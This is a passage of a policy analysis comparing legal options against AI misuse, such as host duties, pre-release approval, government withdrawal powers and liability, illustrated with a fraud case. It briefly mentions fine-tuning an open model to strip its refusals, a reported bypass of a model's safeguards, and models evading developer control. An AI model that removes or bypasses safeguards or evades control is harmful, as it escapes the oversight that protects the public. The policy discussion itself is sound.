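An open-weight provider can't calculate a rate because it has no traffic to measure. It could report altered versions it has found, warnings it has sent and hosts' replies, but a low number might only mean that it hadn't searched. Reporting also does not stop misuse by itself. It would lead providers to keep and examine more of lawful users' conversations, and small companies would struggle to pay for the sampling and audits unless the law exempted them.

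### Identity checks for customers of powerful models

Proposals for compulsory customer checks have mostly concerned computing power. Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), suggested that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing to train advanced models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. These schemes would identify a company building a dangerous model, but a fraudster sending a few thousand requests to an existing model uses far too little computing to trigger them.

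A rule aimed at misuse would instead require identity checks when a customer asked for a powerful capability or came back after a ban. The checks would make it more worthwhile for a hosted provider to look for misuse, because a banned user couldn't return within minutes under another name. People could still pass them with stolen identities, and lawful users would give up some privacy or, if they lacked accepted documents, lose access. A regulator could test compliance fairly easily by sending sham applicants with forged papers. Large firms would find the checks easier to handle, particularly if customers were more willing to show their passports to a well-known company than to a start-up.

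Identity checks make little sense for open-weight models, because one verified person can download the weights and share them with others. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and security, objects to export controls on open models because they would force developers to run identity checks, "destroying the core of open access", and would do little about domestic misuse.

### Duties on hosts and on companies that modify models

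After an open model is released, other companies may have more control over its use than the original provider. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on open models, describes firms that provide access to models as often the best positioned to act on misuse. A duty on these firms would begin when they were notified of misuse or discovered it themselves. A download site would have to remove a model advertised for crime, and a company running the model for customers would have to investigate those customers. A cloud company that only rents out machines would act on reports about a customer without reading everyone's data. The original provider would have to pass on what it knew about the misuse.

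Starting in January 2027, a 2025 amendment to California's AI Transparency Act bars sites from knowingly offering generative systems for download if those systems don't add the hidden labels the law requires. A much cruder idea circulating in Washington in 2026, mentioned in Lawfare, was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Liability would depend on where a model came from rather than what people did with it.

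Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that later changes to a model can undermine rules that bind only its original developer. But the companies that modify models are numerous and varied, which makes them harder to regulate, and regulating them all could stifle useful work. Williams and colleagues expect that original developers will have to reduce the risks of modification. They would regulate modifiers directly where modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

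The EU's current test for modifiers misses the most common problem. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the model in the fraud case, that threshold is 6 × 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 1.8 × 10^18 operations, less than 1/300,000 of the threshold. A better test would depend on what the modification did, for example whether it removed a safeguard and whether the modifier then published the result.

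In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024), Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, divides tasks among those who build, adapt and host a model and those who build applications on it. A law would also have to say who acts when two of them each claim the other is responsible. One workable rule is that whoever receives a credible warning must act on what they control and pass the warning on.

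Open-source developers have reason to fear badly drafted legal duties. According to Slater, California's 2025 age-check law appeared to make people who contributed code to an operating system responsible for verifying users' ages. Legislators later excluded anyone distributing software under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. That exclusion was sensible for volunteers maintaining Linux, but in a misuse law it would also exempt a commercial site offering a voice-cloning model under Apache 2.0.

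Duties on model hosts fail when people use private copies or move to sites in other countries. They may also deny novelists and security engineers access to models that answer difficult questions. Compliance is fairly easy to check, since inspectors can search a public site and send test requests to a host. Small hosts may lack the moderation staff that large ones have, so the law should let them start by responding to notices instead of scanning everything they store.

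### Tests or approval before weights are released

Three bills in Congress would create a system for testing advanced models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law by 5 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills.

| Bill | Status | Standard before release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Revised version of a July bill | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
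| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | New Senate bill | Approval required for advanced models | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |

All three would also let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Developers could release several generations of models in that time.

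An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met federal safety criteria, with the Department of Energy running the tests (Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025)).

The Trump administration chose a voluntary scheme. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing them to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The administration did not publish the framework for implementing the scheme. Conner criticises this in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) because it leaves unclear which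 models are covered.

Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go through the scheme's tests. Exempting open-weight models gets the priorities backwards, because providers can't fix them after release as they can closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes both this exemption and a ban on open models.

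Slater notes that more than 250 organisations had signed the industry's July letter against restricting open models by September. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while supporting rules that would remove what makes open models useful.

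Licensing the release of model weights also raises a constitutional objection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing regime. The US Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), including a short time limit and a prompt decision by a court. These protections would stop an agency from blocking a release of weights by never answering the request.

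Requiring approval before release is the only option that can keep a dangerous ability out of private copies, provided the test includes maliciously altered versions. It also gives developers a reason to look for dangerous abilities early, since they can't publish until someone has checked. Because publication is public, it is easy to tell whether a developer skipped approval, but the quality of the tests is harder to judge. Independent testers have a conflict of interest because they want repeat business from developers. Government evaluators avoid that conflict but need skills that AI companies pay very well for.

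Delay harms lawful users, and a licence that costs millions of dollars would favour large firms. Legislators usually address this with thresholds. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, explains that the Act's basic duties began at 10^26 training operations. Developers needed a safety framework and an annual audit only if they also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Such thresholds protect small companies but leave their models unexamined.

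### Government power to restrict or withdraw a model

The US government used this power on 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026)).

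The software developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded the first failure at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. No government could shut off a model this way if its weights were already public, though it could order domestic hosts to stop serving the model.

The suspension was impressively fast, but by Anthropic's account the case for it was weak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor weaknesses without any bypass. The government did not publish its directive or its reasons,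 so outsiders couldn't weigh the two accounts. Hundreds of millions of people lost access for almost three weeks, until it was restored on 1 July.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the directive's likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department send companies private letters, which the department had used fairly regularly for chips, but never this broadly. Export law was a poor fit for the problem because a method of bypassing a safeguard works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

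Several proposals would give the power a clearer basis. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July House bill that would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency halting powers would take effect almost immediately, well before the rest of the bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) describes these as targeted powers for a "serious and immediate danger".

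Anthropic also supports a statutory power to block unsafe models, but the draft bill it took to Congress would have limited that power narrowly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise the draft (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

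The threshold for withdrawing a whole model should be high because withdrawal affects many lawful users, but it should be lower for smaller steps, such as ordering a provider to repair a filter or suspend one feature. Whatever the threshold, the government should have to give written reasons and let a court review them within days. Otherwise, providers may hesitate to tell officials about a newly found weakness for fear of a shutdown. Large firms can survive a three-week suspension more easily than a start-up with one product, although they are also more likely targets.

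### Liability with protection for those who look and report

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and argues for a new European approach in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Parliament is split, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member argued that if a phone charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative". That comparison fits a defective model better than a sound one misused by a criminal.

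American proposals have a similar limitation. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's network on its own initiative, but probably not a phishing email that a model writes at a fraudster's request.

Liability applies only after harm occurs, so it sets no specific requirements in advance. A hosted provider would have to show that it monitored and responded reasonably. An open-weight provider would have to defend its testing before release and any warnings it gave afterwards. Liability usually fails because victims can't prove which model the criminal used. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to refuse lawful requests, and large firms can afford better lawyers and insurance.

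Liability on its own gives providers an incentive not to look for misuse. Aviation has a good answer to this problem. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, even if the regulator later learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

An AI law could likewise waive fines for a provider that finds a pattern of misuse, reports it within a set time and starts to fix it. Victims should keep their right to compensation, because they did not agree to the waiver. The waiver should also lapse if the provider reports the pattern but then does nothing more about it. Employees who report violations need protection too, since they may know that the company abandoned a search for misuse. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*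 criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Enforcement against misusers and stronger public defences

A government can also pursue the people who misuse a model instead of regulating the model itself. The June executive order directs enforcement resources towards criminal misuse of AI and includes upgrades to the government's cyber defences (OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*). In Congress, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act of 2025 would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. Tougher penalties would probably do little to deter gangs that don't expect to face an American court.

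Defences can work even if no one finds the criminal. Since October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. Banks may also delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

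Measures like these work whether the fraudster used a hosted model, a private copy or no AI at all. Providers of both kinds would have little to do beyond answering police requests and sharing what they know about fraud methods. Regulators can check banks' refunds and delays from payment records, and the rules don't give large AI companies an advantage. Lawful customers face delayed transfers and probably higher bank charges. The measures also don't cover harms that a bank can't refund, such as injuries from an attack on a hospital. Because this option doesn't make providers look for misuse, it works better alongside a duty to correct than in place of one.

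### The fraud case under each option

Without any new law, the four cooperative hosts ban 80% of their 450 fraudsters, or 360 people. Suppose a quarter of those banned install their own copy, another quarter move to the fifth host, and the rest give up. That leaves 820 people using the model for fraud, 18% fewer than before.

A general duty to correct, or a specific duty on hosts, would also bind the fifth host. The total would then fall to 640, with 360 people giving up, as in the earlier example where every host cooperated. Binding one reluctant company would double the reduction to 36%. The original developer could make a small but useful contribution by sending all five hosts the same test cases.

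Reporting would help regulators find that company. Suppose 3 million people use the model through the four cooperative hosts and 100,000 through the fifth. Before any bans, fraudsters make up 0.015% of users on the four and 0.15% on the fifth, ten times the share. A host that ignores warnings is unlikely to volunteer this figure, so the regulator would need to run its own test frauds to expose it.

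Identity checks would keep banned users from returning. If 120 of the 360 who gave up would otherwise have opened new accounts, the checks would keep the total from rising back to 760. But the hosts would have to check 3.1 million people, about 26,000 for each fraudster kept out. Checking only new accounts that resemble banned ones would catch many of the same people with far fewer checks.

Requiring approval before release would almost certainly not have stopped this model. It is far below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and all three bills concern the most advanced models. Even if every model had to be tested, the results would have shown only that this one writes good emails, as many others do. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained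 that the Great American AI Act did nothing about consumer fraud.

If the government ordered all five hosts to withdraw the model, and a quarter of their 600 fraudsters installed private copies, 550 fraudsters in total would still be using it, compared with 640 under the host duty. The order would stop 90 more fraudsters from using the model but cut off 3.1 million users, about 34,000 for each additional fraudster stopped. Many of those 90 would switch to another model.

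Liability would add little here, because most of the losses are purely financial and few victims could show which model wrote the email. The fifth host is the most likely defendant, because it received warnings and kept serving the same customers.

Payment defences would work even against fraudsters who use private copies. If banks stopped 30% of the thefts, and each fraudster stole about the same amount, losses would fall by 30% with no action by any AI company. Combined with the host duty, payment defences would cut losses by 55%, since the 640 remaining fraudsters would succeed only 70% as often. For this kind of misuse, the best combination is therefore a duty on every host, tests of whether hosts are looking for misuse, and better protection at the bank. The ranking would be very different for biological weapons, because banks cannot delay an outbreak and even one private copy may be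 an unacceptable risk.

| Option | Trigger | Reaches the misuse? | Rewards looking? | Can compliance be checked? | Favours large firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to correct | Credible report or own discovery | Hosted use, yes; private copies, barely | No, unless the law also requires monitoring | Partly, from notices and repair records | Slightly |
| Reporting of misuse rates | Fixed dates | Not directly | Only if detection rates are published too | Yes, with audits and test frauds | Yes, without an exemption for small firms |
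| Identity checks | Request for a powerful capability, or return after a ban | Repeat offenders on hosted services | Yes, because bans last longer | Yes, with sham applicants | Yes |
| Duties on hosts and modifiers | Notice or own discovery | Hosted copies and public downloads | Only with outside tests | Mostly | Somewhat |
| Approval before release | Plan to publish a model above a threshold | Rare, dangerous abilities, including in private copies | Yes, before release | Yes, if the testers are independent and skilled | Yes, unless small models are exempt |
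| Power to restrict or withdraw | Serious, imminent danger | All hosted use; only new downloads of open weights | No, if reporting a weakness risks a shutdown | Yes, for hosted models | Somewhat |
| Liability with protection for reporting | Harm, with protection after a prompt report | Where victims can prove which model was used | Yes, if the protection is clear | In court, often years later | Somewhat |
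| Enforcement and public defences | A crime or a suspicious payment | Yes for fraud, whichever model was used | No effect | Yes, for banks | No |
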